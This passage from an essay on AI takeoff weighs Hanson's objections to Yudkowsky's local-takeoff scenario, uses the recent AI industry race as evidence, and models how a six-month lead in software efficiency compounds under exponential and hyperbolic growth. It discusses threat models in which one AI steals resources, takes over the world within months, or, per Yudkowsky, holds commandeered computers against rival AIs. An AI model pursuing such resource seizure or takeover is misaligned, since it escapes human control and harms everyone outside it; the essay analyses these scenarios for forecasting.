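Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He criticizes a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture, which helps it find several more. The team's AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or improving itself, and takes over within days to months. Hanson compared this to a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

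Hanson listed fifteen objections. Several concern how complex minds are. He wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, and that a brain resembles a city or an economy, in which a mass of good detail matters more than the overall plan. Others concern research, where he thought most progress does not come from a few geniuses. The list is very compressed. One reader complained that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less strongly than he implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

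Hanson explained the point about complexity more fully in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one compared with the world economy. He thought intelligence was similarly divided, so an insight in one area would not help an AI compete in all the others. Large language models count against this, because a single training run can make a model better at programming, mathematics and translation at once. They fit his other claim better, since they required large teams, enormous amounts of hardware and many small improvements.

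J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who commented on Muehlhauser's post, also doubted that a single AI would explode in capability. He expected that once AI visibly worked, it would attract money and talent, which would speed up progress and attract more money. The same thing had happened in aviation after the Wright brothers showed Europe that aeroplanes worked. Investment in AI since Hall's comment has followed his description closely. This feedback loop spans a whole industry, and any company that can raise money can join it.

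### What the present race can show

In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them. Leads widen when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when competitors start with unequal resources, or when winning one round helps in the next. They narrow when information leaks or when competitors share standards or buy from one another. Yudkowsky added the speed of the feedback loop in which a competitor's output becomes its input.

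Information about AI has leaked quickly so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability that anyone could download. Four months is a short lead for such an important idea. But OpenAI had put its model on sale, so everyone knew the idea worked, and human researchers did most of the work at both companies.

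Epoch AI's index of model ability can similarly be used to track how often the company with the best released model changes and how far downloadable models trail. Such figures would be good evidence against a permanent lead among companies that release their models, but they can't show how far ahead a company is with an unreleased model.

The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up comes largely from unreleased models, and public scores barely show it. The start of a local takeoff would look to outsiders like a growing gap between internal and public models, but the gap would also grow if companies took longer to test their models before release.

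Whether a leading company's resources are tiny depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI's $7 billion of spending on computing in 2024 was less than a hundredth of 1% of world output, but about a third of Davidson's estimate of world spending on AI software research in 2023, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The need for so much computing power makes a takeoff from a basement unlikely, but it also leaves only a few companies able to run a huge number of AI researchers. It is therefore evidence against the smallest version of Yudkowsky's scenario, not against a local takeoff in general.

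### What a lead of six months is worth

The software loop can run inside one company because it needs only AI researchers and the chips the company already has. The hardware loop extends beyond one company because better chips depend on equipment makers, factories and power supplies in many countries. Davidson's 2023 model uses a single total for the world's research spending, so it doesn't show whether one developer would gain a large lead. Chan and colleagues consider a single leading developer, but the size of its lead would depend on its rivals.

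Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the follower's. Under exponential growth, software efficiency doubles every seven months. Under hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes seven months and later ones take less (with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.6). The last column has the same returns to research as the hyperbolic case, but each improvement helps only at the end of a six-month round.

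| Months since the leader started | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Same returns, six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 1.8 | about 330 | 2.2 |

The follower is never more than six months behind. Under exponential growth, it would need 1.8 times as many chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader. Under hyperbolic growth, it would need 3.5 times as many after two years and about 330 times as many after three. With six-month rounds, the lead gives only a little more advantage than under exponential growth, even though r is 1.6. The length of a round therefore affects one company's chance of pulling away as well as the speed of the whole takeoff.

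The same numbers apply if the follower does no research of its own and copies everything the leader does after six months. Leaks would reach the follower as quickly as before, but the same delay would leave it further and further behind as the leader sped up. In his first reason for expecting smaller leads, Hanson assumed that the pioneers' head start is a fixed fraction of a doubling time. The gap would then stay at 1.8, but the copying delay would have to shrink from six months to about six weeks by month 30. Job changes and published papers can't spread ideas that much faster. A follower's own AI researchers might shorten the delay enough by working out for themselves what the leader had done, provided they were not too far behind.

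A limit on software efficiency would let the follower catch up. If efficiency could rise at most a thousandfold, the leader would reach that limit in month 33, when its software would be about 16 times as efficient as the follower's. The follower would reach it six months later, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop the follower. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI that had taken over other people's computers might then defend them against rival AIs.
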